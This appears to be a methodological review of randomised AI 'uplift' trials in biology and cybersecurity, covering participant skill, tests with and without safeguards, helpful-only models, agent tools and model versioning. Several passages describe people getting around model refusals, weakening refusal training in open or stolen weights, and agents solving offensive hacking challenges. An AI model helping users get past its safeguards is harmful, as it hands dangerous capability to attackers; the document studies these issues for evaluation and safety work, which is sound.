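When a trial finds little or no uplift, the model may be of little help, or it may be able to help a lot but few participants manage to get that help from it. An average gain of 3 points could mean that everyone gains 3 points, or that one person in ten gains 30 and the rest gain nothing. These two cases have very different implications for misuse.

A model can affect participants even when its average effect is zero. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* explains that statisticians use the term "sharp null hypothesis" for the stronger claim that a treatment has no effect on any individual. If a fifth of participants gain 12 points and the others lose 3 because they follow wrong answers, the average effect is zero but the sharp null is false.

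Hong and colleagues think that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained novices, and that their own trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve. They don't claim to know how much each contributes, but their data hint at both. The wrong DNA sequences in the cloning task suggest that the model was weak, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, which suggests that many participants did not use all the help available. Righetti notes that nobody yet knows whether photographs would have made a difference.

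The evidence that the models were weak is also less decisive than it looks, because a more skilled user might have caught the wrong sequences and got a correct answer with a follow-up question. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the models' limitations, since both groups reported similar effort and frustration. Those similar reports are a reason to doubt that the tasks had simply become harder for the AI group, but people who never learned to use a good model well would also lose faith in it.

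Researchers can add comparisons that help to separate the two explanations:

| Added comparison | Result that suggests weak use | Result that suggests a weak model |
|---|---|---|
| The model does the task alone | It does much better than the people who used it | It does no better than the control group |
| Skilled AI users, also new to the subject, do the task with and without the model | They gain much more than unskilled users | They gain as little as unskilled users |
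| A random half of the AI group gets extra training in using AI | The trained half does better | Good training makes no difference |
| Experts read the participants' chats | The model gave correct help that people missed or misapplied | The model gave wrong answers to clear questions |

Testing the model by itself, training participants to use it, and reading their chats are each inconclusive alone. A model may do badly by itself because the researchers prompted it badly, and training may fail because the lessons were poor. The chats are easy to collect and can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but they cannot show what would have happened if the participant had asked a better question.

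*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to write down before the trial how they expect the model to help and how that could fail, and to decide how they would detect each failure. People might ignore the tool, copy its errors or put in less effort, or the task might not suit the model. The paper treats null results as uninterpretable without such an account, which goes a little too far. A large trial with a narrow confidence interval around zero would still show that these participants gained little on average with this set-up, even if nobody knew why.

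### When average skill belongs in the answer

Adjusting for skill would be a mistake for some questions. For example, a government may want to know how many more people can complete a laboratory procedure now that chatbots are widely available. That estimate has to include people who type one vague question and give up. Researchers who recruit enthusiasts or train everyone will overstate the effect on the public.

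Lund and Matthews argue for identifying the decision-maker early, because different decision-makers care about different populations. In their example of a heart drug trial, national guideline writers care about every eligible patient in the country, while a hospital network cares about its own patients. In an uplift trial, participants' poor prompting can likewise be part of what the decision-maker needs to know. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes a compatible recommendation for drug safety, to report the effect at each level of a modifier and not just adjust for it.

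*Pragmatic clinical trials in the context of regulation of medicines* argues that participants need not mirror the target population, and that generalising is only worth discussing once the comparison within the trial is sound. This argument works well if a treatment affects everyone in much the same way. It is harder to accept for chatbots, because users have to ask for help and then judge whether it is any good.

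The case for testing people with average AI skill is convincing when the question is about typical people today, but much less so when officials use the result to judge a model that will remain available for years. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Typical users are also the wrong participants for a test of the most a model could contribute. Most of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought participants in such tests should be trained in using AI or already familiar with it.

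Often nobody knows how skilled the relevant population is. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) deals with this kind of problem by calculating the result under a range of assumptions about the missing information. In the radio example, the average uplift could be anywhere from 3 points, if nobody in the population is skilled, to 30 points, if everybody is. It reaches 15 points when (15 − 3) ÷ (30 − 3), or about 44%, of the population is skilled. Officials who would act on an uplift of 15 points would then need to judge only whether the true share is above or below 44%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

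## Should participants get a model with or without its safeguards?

Safeguards make skill with AI matter in another way, because users may have to get past refusals to get any help. A trial that uses a version without safeguards measures what the model could contribute, which may be very different from the help a member of the public would get.

### Three set-ups and what each one estimates

Suppose the developer of the radio trial's chatbot considered aerials a dangerous subject. It trained the model to decline questions about them and added a classifier to block any aerial advice the model still gave. With the classifier off, participants would receive the advice it had blocked, but the model might still decline many questions. A helpful-only version would answer all of them as well as it could.

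| Set-up | Protections that remain | What the trial estimates | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Trained refusals, often classifiers too | Uplift after protections | Anyone with an account |
| Classifiers off | Trained refusals | Something in between | The developer |
| Helpful-only model | Few or none | Uplift from the model's capability without protections | The developer, or anyone able to modify a model with published weights |

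Results from a model with its classifiers off are the hardest to interpret, because the remaining protection depends on how firmly the developer trained the model to refuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gives some idea of how much protection can remain. Anthropic tested the model on a large set of single requests that clearly broke the company's rules, on subjects from cyber attacks to biological weapons. The model responded harmlessly to 98.43% of them without the company's new protections and to 98.76% with them, so refusal training alone handled nearly all of them. In biology, the new protections blocked every remaining harmful response. Most of the failures involved requests whose harmful purpose was less obvious.

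Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues used models with the classifiers off, but they were pursuing harmless goals with low-risk materials. Few of their questions would have looked like blatant requests for harmful help, so trained refusals probably hindered them less than they would hinder someone openly planning an attack.

Harmless substitute tasks also create a problem for trials of the public product. Someone growing a harmless virus will meet fewer refusals than someone asking about a dangerous one, so the trial can overstate how much a protected model would help a real attacker. Such a trial also leaves out protections that work outside the conversation. Anthropic monitors its platforms for signs of misuse and can act against the people responsible, but a volunteer in an approved study doesn't face that risk. On the other hand, an attacker may be more willing than a volunteer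 to keep trying after a refusal.

Knowing the uplift both with and without protections makes it possible to allow for users who get around them. Suppose 20% of people build the radio with the internet alone, 24% with the public chatbot and 45% with the helpful-only version. The uplift is 4 percentage points with protections and 25 without. If a share b of the people we are worried about can get around the protections completely, and the rest cannot get around them at all, the average uplift among them is

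b × 25 + (1 − b) × 4.

This comes to 6.1 points if one person in ten can do it and 14.5 points if half can. A trial of the public product alone would have reported 4 points and would not have shown how much higher the figure could be.

### Why outside researchers rarely get a helpful-only model

Anyone can buy access to the public version of a model such as Claude, but a helpful-only version exists only if the developer makes one. Even developers don't always have one ready. Anthropic uses helpful-only models in its uplift studies "when available".

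Sharing such a model is also risky, since anyone who gained access to it could ask it for dangerous help. Anthropic argues that trusted parties need access without safeguards in limited cases, because otherwise nobody can assess the most a model could do. Those parties can include outsiders, such as the staff from the consulting firm Deloitte who tested both helpful-only and standard versions of Claude. But they worked as part of Anthropic's own evaluation, not as an independent team that chose its own question and could publish whatever it found.

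Giving participants an unprotected model can require demanding precautions. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), all participants were US citizens or permanent residents, passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. Those with access to the unprotected model also had to work at a secure site, where staff watched them and took away their phones. The model ran on isolated servers and was available only during the experiment. These precautions are manageable for five-hour sessions but would be much harder to maintain in an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people, which may be one reason why researchers running long trials settle for turning the classifiers off.

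### OpenAI's study gave experts and students different versions

The OpenAI study also shows what can go wrong when a trial uses two set-ups. Researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone answered five written questions about different stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

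Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and by 0.25 points among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had standard GPT-4 with its refusals, so the results don't show whether experts benefit more from AI.

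| Gain in accuracy (out of 10) | Standard GPT-4 | Research-only GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | No data |
| Experts | No data | 0.88 |

Each gain comes from a fair comparison with similar people who had only the internet. The 0.63-point gap between the two gains could reflect expertise, the version of the model, familiarity with AI, or chance. About half the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI saw the research-only version as a way to make up for the experts' inexperience with AI, because they would not need to know how to get around refusals. That is a sensible way to find out what experts could get from the model, but it prevents a clean comparison with the students.

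Refusals alone probably don't explain the gap. The researchers searched for typical refusal phrases and found them in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. If students would otherwise have gained 0.88 points and got no benefit from any conversation containing a refusal, their average gain would have fallen only to about 0.79. Refusals could have reduced the gain more if they affected the most important questions, or if students stopped asking certain things because they expected a refusal. The count is also uncertain. When the researchers had GPT-4 look for refusals and technical errors instead, it found 28 affected responses among the students and 17 among the experts, a much smaller contrast.

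The two versions differed in other ways too. In a small sample of conversations, the research-only model wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more figures and cited web sources more readily, though it had invented some of them. The graders gave marks for completeness, so its longer answers could have raised the experts' scores even on questions that standard GPT-4 would have answered.

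### RAND's study used only protected models

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet. The other eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots, both public models from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards on. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the task over seven weeks. Judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and the teams with a chatbot averaged 0.22 points lower than those without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64).

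The chat records and interviews show that safeguards affected the teams' work. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. One team said it was hard to use even as a research assistant. LLM B discussed the subject more readily, but one team needed four or five attempts to get some answers. Its users also spent time checking its answers.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models of the time. Their main comparison cannot establish this, because a team with a model could do no better than a team with only the internet either because the model knew too little or because it refused to help. The comparison does show that these models gave no clear advantage with their safeguards in place, although 12 teams are too few to rule out a moderate one.

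There is some evidence that the models had little more to offer even to teams that got around their safeguards. One team with LLM B said it could do so easily, yet its plan scored 3.24, while the internet-only team with the same scenario scored 3.57. RAND also added a team of people highly experienced with language models because, according to Walsh (2024), other teams were struggling with the safety features. The new team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of all, but this seems to have come from careful reading of published biology papers, with no visible contribution from the team's skill at getting around safeguards. The score may also be a little high, since only half the usual number of judges assessed the plan and it skipped a discussion stage that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Because each case involves only one team, this evidence is suggestive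 at best.

Using models with safeguards also makes a trial harder to compare with later ones. Anthropic contrasts RAND's null result with the clear uplift in its own planning trials and points out that models had become substantially better by mid-2025. But Anthropic's participants also used Claude with its safeguards removed, had up to two days instead of seven weeks, and had their plans scored by different judges. Some of the apparent progress between the two trials may come from the absence of refusals. OpenAI was more careful on this point and listed its research-only model among the possible reasons its conclusion differed from RAND's.

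### Did safeguards hold anyone back in the 2026 trial of written tasks?

Zhang and colleagues gave novices public models with their normal safeguards and still found a large uplift. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". They infer that current protections hardly reduce dangerous use in biology under realistic conditions, but the percentage is much weaker evidence for this than it seems.

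After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. A language model then labeled these notes. One label, "jailbreak difficulty", was for people who described struggling with safety filters or refusals. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer despite its safeguards.) This label applied to 10.4%, and the 89.6% is everyone else. The suggested questions for the notes covered times when the model was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but none asked about refusals. Someone who met several refusals but wrote about something else would count as having had no difficulty. The notes therefore don't fully support the statement in the paper's abstract that most participants "reported little difficulty".

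It is also unclear whether 89.6% is a percentage of people. The trial had only 57 participants, but all the percentages for the AI condition in the same set of results fit a total of 77 (10.4%, for example, is 8 out of 77). The researchers may have counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each set of problems a person worked on.

We can't tell how often refusals happened from another label, "LLM refusal", because the researchers' list of definitions doesn't explain what it meant. The label applied to 24.7% of the AI condition, but also to 22.1% of the control condition, whose members had no model that could refuse them.

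*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, further objects that only one of the trial's tasks, the long virology exercise, was likely to trigger safeguards. The post is not an authoritative source, but the trial's data allow a partial test of its argument. The virology exercise did trigger safeguards when Zhang and colleagues ran four models on it without human users, with two of them refusing most or all of the prompts.

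About 15 people took part in the most sensitive exercise, and perhaps seven or eight of them had AI. If all of those with AI had complained about refusals and nobody else in the trial had, around 90% of participants would still have shown no sign of difficulty, whether the total was 77 or somewhat smaller. We therefore can't tell from the overall percentage whether the safeguards failed everywhere or obstructed every AI user in that exercise.

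The blog post goes too far in saying that only one exercise mattered. The paper mentions refusals outside that exercise, and other problem sets dealt with human pathogens. But many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory methods, and answering those isn't necessarily a safeguard failure.

The virology exercise was also the one where AI gave participants no advantage. The researchers' explanation is that everyone had already received the key paper. That may be right, but refusals are another possible cause, and the researchers acknowledge them as a limitation of that result. If refusals contributed, the safeguards worked best on the task that most resembled misuse, which is nearly the opposite of the researchers' conclusion. There is too little evidence to settle this. Two of the four models did answer, so a participant who was refused could probably have switched to another.

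### What a refusal costs the user

How much a refusal matters depends on whether the participant can get the answer another way. One RAND team complained that its chatbot would not be specific about information that was "all public online". In that case the participant loses only the time it takes to search, which may be only a few minutes. If the web has no clear answer, or a novice wouldn't recognise it, the refusal removes the help that the trial is meant to measure.

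The lost time matters more when the task is shorter. Fifteen minutes spent rewording questions is 17% of the 90 minutes that Zhang and colleagues allowed for most written questions, but less than 0.2% of the 156 hours available to each participant in the laboratory trial.

The students in OpenAI's study spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around GPT-4's safeguards. That may not have hurt their scores much, because the median student finished in just over three of the five hours allowed, and only two of the study's 100 participants ran out of time. Some students may still have given up on a line of questioning that would have helped them. The RAND teams were more likely to be hindered by delays because their task was so large, and one team using LLM B wished the model were faster. None of these studies measured how much time refusals took up, so it is unclear whether refusals usually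 lower people's results or mainly annoy them.

Participants' own impressions are a poor substitute for that measurement. The RAND team that said it had got the information it needed from LLM B met little resistance from the model, but produced the lowest-scoring plan of the 12.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter malicious users better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. Their trial didn't randomly compare the two approaches, so this is still a hypothesis. If developers adopted the idea, asking participants about safeguards would be even less informative, because those who were misled would report no trouble with them. A researcher reading the chats could also mistake the false answers for ordinary errors and underestimate the model's capabilities.

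### Is a helpful-only version as capable as the released model?

A model without safeguards can do worse than the same model with them. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the released versions scored higher than the helpful-only ones on one of two long virology tasks that the models carried out by themselves. The system card doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that a helpful-only model is trained separately, and may start from an earlier version or miss later improvements. Anthropic also noticed that versions from different points in training had different strengths.

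For the other virology task, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 for a part that the main model had refused, and included the result in the main model's overall score. This is a reasonable way to estimate what the model could do if it never refused, but it works only because researchers can split an automated test into parts and rerun them. A participant in an uplift trial works with one version for hours, so researchers can't redo one part with another version and combine the results afterwards.

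Developers can also test several versions and use the highest score. This is cautious, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. Testing every version in a human trial would require a new group of participants each time. Developers could instead run automated tests on the helpful-only and released versions before the trial. If the helpful-only version does clearly worse on questions that both will answer, the uplift measured with it may understate how much the released model could help someone who got past the refusals.

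Trials sometimes use an older version of a model because the newest isn't ready. Anthropic believes the version of Claude Sonnet 4 in its planning trial was probably less capable than the one it released. That could explain part of the difference in measured uplift between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

Removing safeguards also doesn't guarantee that people get everything they need. Every participant in that trial made at least one critical mistake in their plan, including those given Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, whose mistakes could not have been caused by refusals.

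### Why the unprotected case matters even if safeguards work

Testing a model without its safeguards can be useful even if they stop nearly everyone, because safeguards can fail or change after release, and some people will not be using the developer's protected service.

This is clearest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that a computer needs to run it. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring, and can train it further to weaken its refusals. The developer can't recall copies already downloaded. For such a model, a trial with all the safeguards in place describes only users who don't remove or weaken them.

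Theft would have a similar effect on a model that its developer meant to keep private. The stolen weights would still include the refusal training, but the thief could try to remove it, and no outside classifier would check the answers. Anthropic's stricter standard for Claude Opus 4 therefore includes security controls as well as protections on how people use the model. Anyone able to steal and run a large model is probably more skilled and better equipped than the novices in these trials, so even results from novices using a helpful-only model may be a poor guide to what a thief could do.

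If researchers can test only one version, the helpful-only model is usually better for deciding whether a model needs strong protections. If a large trial finds almost no uplift with a helpful-only version that is as capable as the released one, protections have little uplift to prevent, at least for people like the participants and for that kind of task. A null result from a trial of the public product, such as RAND's, would not justify the same conclusion.

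If the helpful-only model produces a large uplift, the next step is to measure how much of it the safeguards remove. Researchers could randomly assign similar people to the public product, the helpful-only model or the internet alone. OpenAI could have come close to this by giving some of its experts standard GPT-4, but splitting the 25 experts who used the model would have left very small groups.

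## What do web search, several models and agent tools add?

Whether a model can search the web, look at photographs or run programs affects how much it can help people, even if its safeguards stay the same. In the three standalone biology trials with novices, everyone in the AI group had the same tools, so the separate effect of each tool is unknown.

### Web search

Suppose a participant in the radio trial asks a chatbot which frequency the station uses. A model relying only on its training may be wrong, but one with web access can find the station's own page. Search makes the AI group more accurate here, but people in the control group can open the same page, so search adds to the uplift only if they would have missed the page, found it too late or failed to understand it. When the control group has internet access, a search tool therefore increases the measured uplift mainly by saving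 time and helping participants find the right sources.

In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that the AI group ran fewer web searches than the control group and used chatbots more than any single website, so chatbots seem to have replaced some of the searching. In the cloning task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

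In the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, 93.5% of the participants with AI reported using it for research. But when participants named the most useful kind of help, 35% chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. Participants may not know what improved their answers, but their choices suggest that much of what they valued would not have come from a better search engine.

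The trial reveals little about what unlimited use of a research tool would add. Participants could get only one Gemini Deep Research report an hour, which meant at most two on a 90-minute question, and the researchers advised them to use the tool sparingly.

Web access can also spoil a test by letting participants find the answers. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants discovered that questions from two of the eight problem sets were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on one set early and asked people not to look at the answers to the other. An AI search tool makes this harder to prevent, because it might return a published answer the participant wasn't looking for. New tasks avoid the problem. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), for example, used new challenges from a live event.

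### Several models

People with access to several models can check one model's answer against another's, but the benefit depends on what they do when the answers conflict. Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of true-or-false questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%, and they will disagree on the other 42%. A novice who can't tell which answer is right and picks at random will be right on half of the disagreements, for a total of 49 + 21 = 70%, the same as with one model.

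The novice can still use the second model to find the answers that most need checking against another source, which are those where the two models disagree. When the two agree, they are right 49 times out of 58, or 84% of the time. With a third model of the same quality, the novice could take the majority answer and be right on about 78% of the questions. All these gains shrink if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

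In the written trial, 51.9% of participants with AI expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Many evidently noticed conflicts they could not easily resolve.

When participants can choose between models, researchers also can't attribute the result to any one of them. Participants may turn to a second model only after the first has failed, so the second gets the harder questions and looks worse than it is. Records of how much text each model produced show what people used, but not which answers helped them. Hong and colleagues blocked models from other developers to limit the variation in the help people received, but that still left three model families. Zhang and colleagues wanted to imitate a malicious user who consults several models, so the combined effect was the right thing to measure. That effect is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to release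 a particular model.

### Photographs, voice and video

A photograph can give a model information that a novice can't describe. For example, someone whose cells are dying may not know the name for what they see but can upload a picture of it. Many participants in the laboratory trial never sent a photograph.

A human teacher can see a student's problem and also show the student how to fix it. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than a text conversation can. They think novices may need different interfaces, such as augmented reality, which displays information over the user's view of the bench.

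The camera-and-voice version of ChatGPT that the Los Alamos team tried before its pilot was closer to this. Volunteers had other problems with it besides the invented red button. They had trouble positioning the camera to show their workspace, and some disliked the voice or found that the system interrupted them with questions too often. The team gave them only general instructions for using it and considered the interface less refined than those of the main public products, so this is weak evidence about what video can do with a better interface and some practice.

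When the team switched to o1 for the pilot, the model, the interface and the research mode changed together, so it is unclear which change reduced the equipment errors. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* still predicts that vision and voice will be essential to an AI laboratory assistant for unskilled people. It also warns that changing the interface alone could raise or lower uplift. If so, a trial's result may stop applying when a developer redesigns its app, even if the model stays the same.

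### Agents that carry out the steps

An agent is a model with software that lets it take a series of actions, such as running commands and reading the results, until it finishes a task. A chatbot user has to ask about each step, carry it out and report back any errors. An agent does much of this by itself, so the user's skill at writing prompts matters less.

Suppose a computer task has five steps and a failure at any of them ruins the attempt. With a chatbot, an unskilled user gets each step right 80% of the time and a skilled user 90% of the time. The unskilled user then has a 33% chance of finishing (0.8⁵) and the skilled user a 59% chance (0.9⁵), a gap of 26 percentage points. Now suppose an agent does four of the steps, getting each right 90% of the time, and leaves one to the user. The unskilled user's chance rises to 52% (0.8 × 0.9⁴) while the skilled user's stays at 59%, so the gap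 shrinks to 7 points. A trial that gave people this agent would find a larger uplift among unskilled users than a trial of the chatbot would, and its result would depend much less on whom it recruited.

#### A cyber trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help with cyber attacks, which RAND ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. The challenges formed three chains, each representing an attack from start to finish. Only half the participants had AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

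The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Splitting the participants by skill makes these estimates imprecise. If half of the 157 participants were novices, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not, and the margin of error on the 18-point increase would be roughly 20 points.

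Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every stage. Similarly, the AI group in the laboratory trial was ahead at nearly every intermediate step but did not complete the core sequence more often.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These figures were not statistically significant either. They also include only people who succeeded, and AI may have changed who succeeded, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are alike. Half of the AI users met refusals, which slowed some of them down.

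#### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and the agent needed little supervision beyond help with processes that had stopped responding. People using chatbots had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost never solved them.

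The models in this retest were publicly available by April 2026, before RAND published the trial in late May. The trial was therefore already out of date as a guide to what the public could use, but it remains good evidence about people using 2025 chatbots.

The retest doesn't measure uplift, because the researchers operated the agent themselves and didn't observe how many novices could install it, notice that it had stalled and get it going again. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the harder challenges are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, and add that chatbots can help with the installation. That seems likely, but only a trial with novices could confirm it. The researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress on a target system, which made the attempt easier than a first attempt would have been.

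It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the agent tools, because the models were newer too. Opus 4.6 might have helped novices a great deal as an ordinary chatbot, and Opus 4.1 might have solved some of the harder challenges if it had been able to run commands. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning novices to the older or newer model, as either a chatbot or an agent.

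Both RAND studies used systems that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because capabilities have outgrown the simpler exercises. An agent that takes an hour to break into an undefended system might be noticed within minutes if someone were defending it.

#### Does the user's expertise still matter?

In one large competition, however, experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while the results were weaker for less skilled teams. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held the three-day, 36-challenge event in November 2025. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the company's comparison of 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not.

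This was not a randomised trial, so teams with agents may have differed from the others in skill or enthusiasm. Hack The Box also sells training, so it benefits if human skill remains valuable. Its *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32. This is weak evidence that AI holds the best teams back, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. If AI made no difference, the top team would have been human-only about 89% of the time.

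The evidence is better on how people divide work with an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The data come from Claude's developer and are observational, so this difference may arise because experts bring tasks that suit long stretches of independent work.

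These findings can be reconciled with RAND's retest. A capture-the-flag challenge has a fixed goal and makes success obvious, which leaves little for an expert to decide. Expertise should matter more when the user has to choose the goal, divide up the project or judge whether a result is valid. The retest also used newer models than were available at the Hack The Box event. An agent may let people with poor prompting skills succeed at well-defined tasks without giving them the judgment a larger project requires.

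Researchers have only begun to study this directly. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) identifies the effect of different levels of human involvement as a gap in the evidence. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* followed 41 people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour event, and also ran agents without human help on the same challenges. This comparison can show whether the person adds anything to the AI, but measuring uplift also requires similar people working without AI.

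*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer to these competitions who used an agent, and compared their results with those of competitors in a national event. The agent seemed to give the newcomer structure and keep them from being overwhelmed, which resembles the onboarding effect in RAND's trial. But the newcomer was already a skilled IT professional, and one person's experience cannot show how most novices would do.

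#### Agents in biology

A software agent can do more when the finished product is a computer file than at a laboratory bench, where someone still has to handle the cells. The largest gap in the trial by Zhang and colleagues was in a programming exercise, where the AI group scored 0.778 and the control group 0.167. About 15 people did each programming task, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but it fits the idea that AI helps most when its output needs little further work from the user.

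Better tools might fix problems like the wrong DNA sequences in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues note that Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised in biology, makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences and generating protocols. They warn against using their result to estimate the effect of models with added tools, such as equipment that automates laboratory work. A tool that corrected the sequences could raise the uplift considerably if bad sequences caused most of the cloning failures, but it would change little if most came from poor handling of the samples.

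### Should researchers fix the set-up or keep it up to date?

Models can change even before a trial ends. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another account of their interviews with practitioners, discusses this as a problem of intervention fidelity, which means that participants receive the treatment the study plan specifies. The pills in a drug trial are the same in the last week as in the first, but the company that provides an AI model may update it, change its filters or alter the software around it.

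The models participants can use may differ between tasks within a single trial. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 became available partway through. Participants had it for 12 of the 17 sessions in which they could attempt the RNA task, but many had probably finished cell culture before it was added. A difference in uplift between the two tasks could therefore come partly from the models.

These additions don't make the comparison with the control group unfair, since everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time. Zhang and colleagues found that adding Claude Opus 4 midway had no significant effect on their results, but only 11% of participants used it, too few to show whether it was better than the other models.

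A trial with a fixed set-up is easier to interpret and repeat. The solutions that Paskov and colleagues collected include versioned snapshots, which are copies of a model that stay the same throughout a study. A snapshot also keeps the old model available for comparison in a later trial. But a frozen model with web access is still not a completely fixed treatment, because web pages change and the research tools that search them may change too.

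Updating the models during a trial reflects how real users switch to newer ones. If a better model comes out partway through, a trial that withholds it will underestimate what people can do by the time the trial ends. This matters most in long trials, which are also the most realistic in other ways. But updating can't keep a trial's results current after it ends, as RAND's retest showed, and it leaves researchers without a clear result for any single model.

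For most trials, it seems better to keep the main set-up fixed and test new models separately. If funding allows, researchers can add another randomly assigned group that gets the new model or tool. Otherwise, they can run the new system on the old tasks without participants, as RAND did. If it easily solves tasks that people with the old system could not, the earlier finding of little uplift no longer applies to what the public can use. If it fails, the finding is somewhat more likely to still hold, although people working with the new system might succeed where it fails alone.

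This kind of check is easy for cyber challenges and much harder for bench work, because a model cannot grow cells by itself. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes running one or more large trials with people, identifying where AI helped them, and turning those moments into tests with text, images and sound that developers could run on every new model. Such tests could measure whether a model recognises a contaminated culture in a photograph, but not whether a novice would think to take the photograph.

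## Why do people assisted by a model often score below the model alone?

In the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices did much better with AI than without it, but on several problem sets they would have scored higher by submitting the best model's answers unchanged. Trials in medicine have found the same kind of shortfall, and one measured where in the conversation it arises.

### Novices and models on the same biology questions

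| Problem set | Novices with AI | Model alone | Time limit for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | 1.5 hours |
| Human pathogen test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) | 4 hours |

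The researchers gave each model the question with no worked examples (zero-shot prompting), while participants had an hour and a half or more to search the web, consult several models and revise their answers. These differences should have helped the participants, so their shortfall on the first two tests is more striking and their lead on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive.

It is less clear whether people and models had the same answer format. Zhang and colleagues write that the models had to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. But they also classify LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam as tests with a single correct choice, and elsewhere they describe Humanity's Last Exam as short-answer. In notes on that exam, one participant mentions answer choices and complains that the model looked for the best answers instead of all the possible ones, which suggests that people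 saw a list too. If the formats differed, some of the gap on these two tests is unrelated to how well people used the models.

The lead on Humanity's Last Exam also depends on very few answers. The schedule had 18 questions with one participant each, and 27.8% equals 5 right answers out of 18. With 4 right, the score would have been 22.2%, almost the same as the best model's. Some of the questions were online in full, which would have helped someone with a web browser more than a model that had only the question.

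Comparing people with the best model is a little unfair, because nobody knew beforehand which model that would be. Someone who copied every answer from an average model would score below the best one without making any mistakes of their own. But this can't fully explain the results on the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench, where assisted novices didn't beat even the average model. Zhang and colleagues count only two problem sets on which assisted novices did beat it, though the scores they report suggest three.

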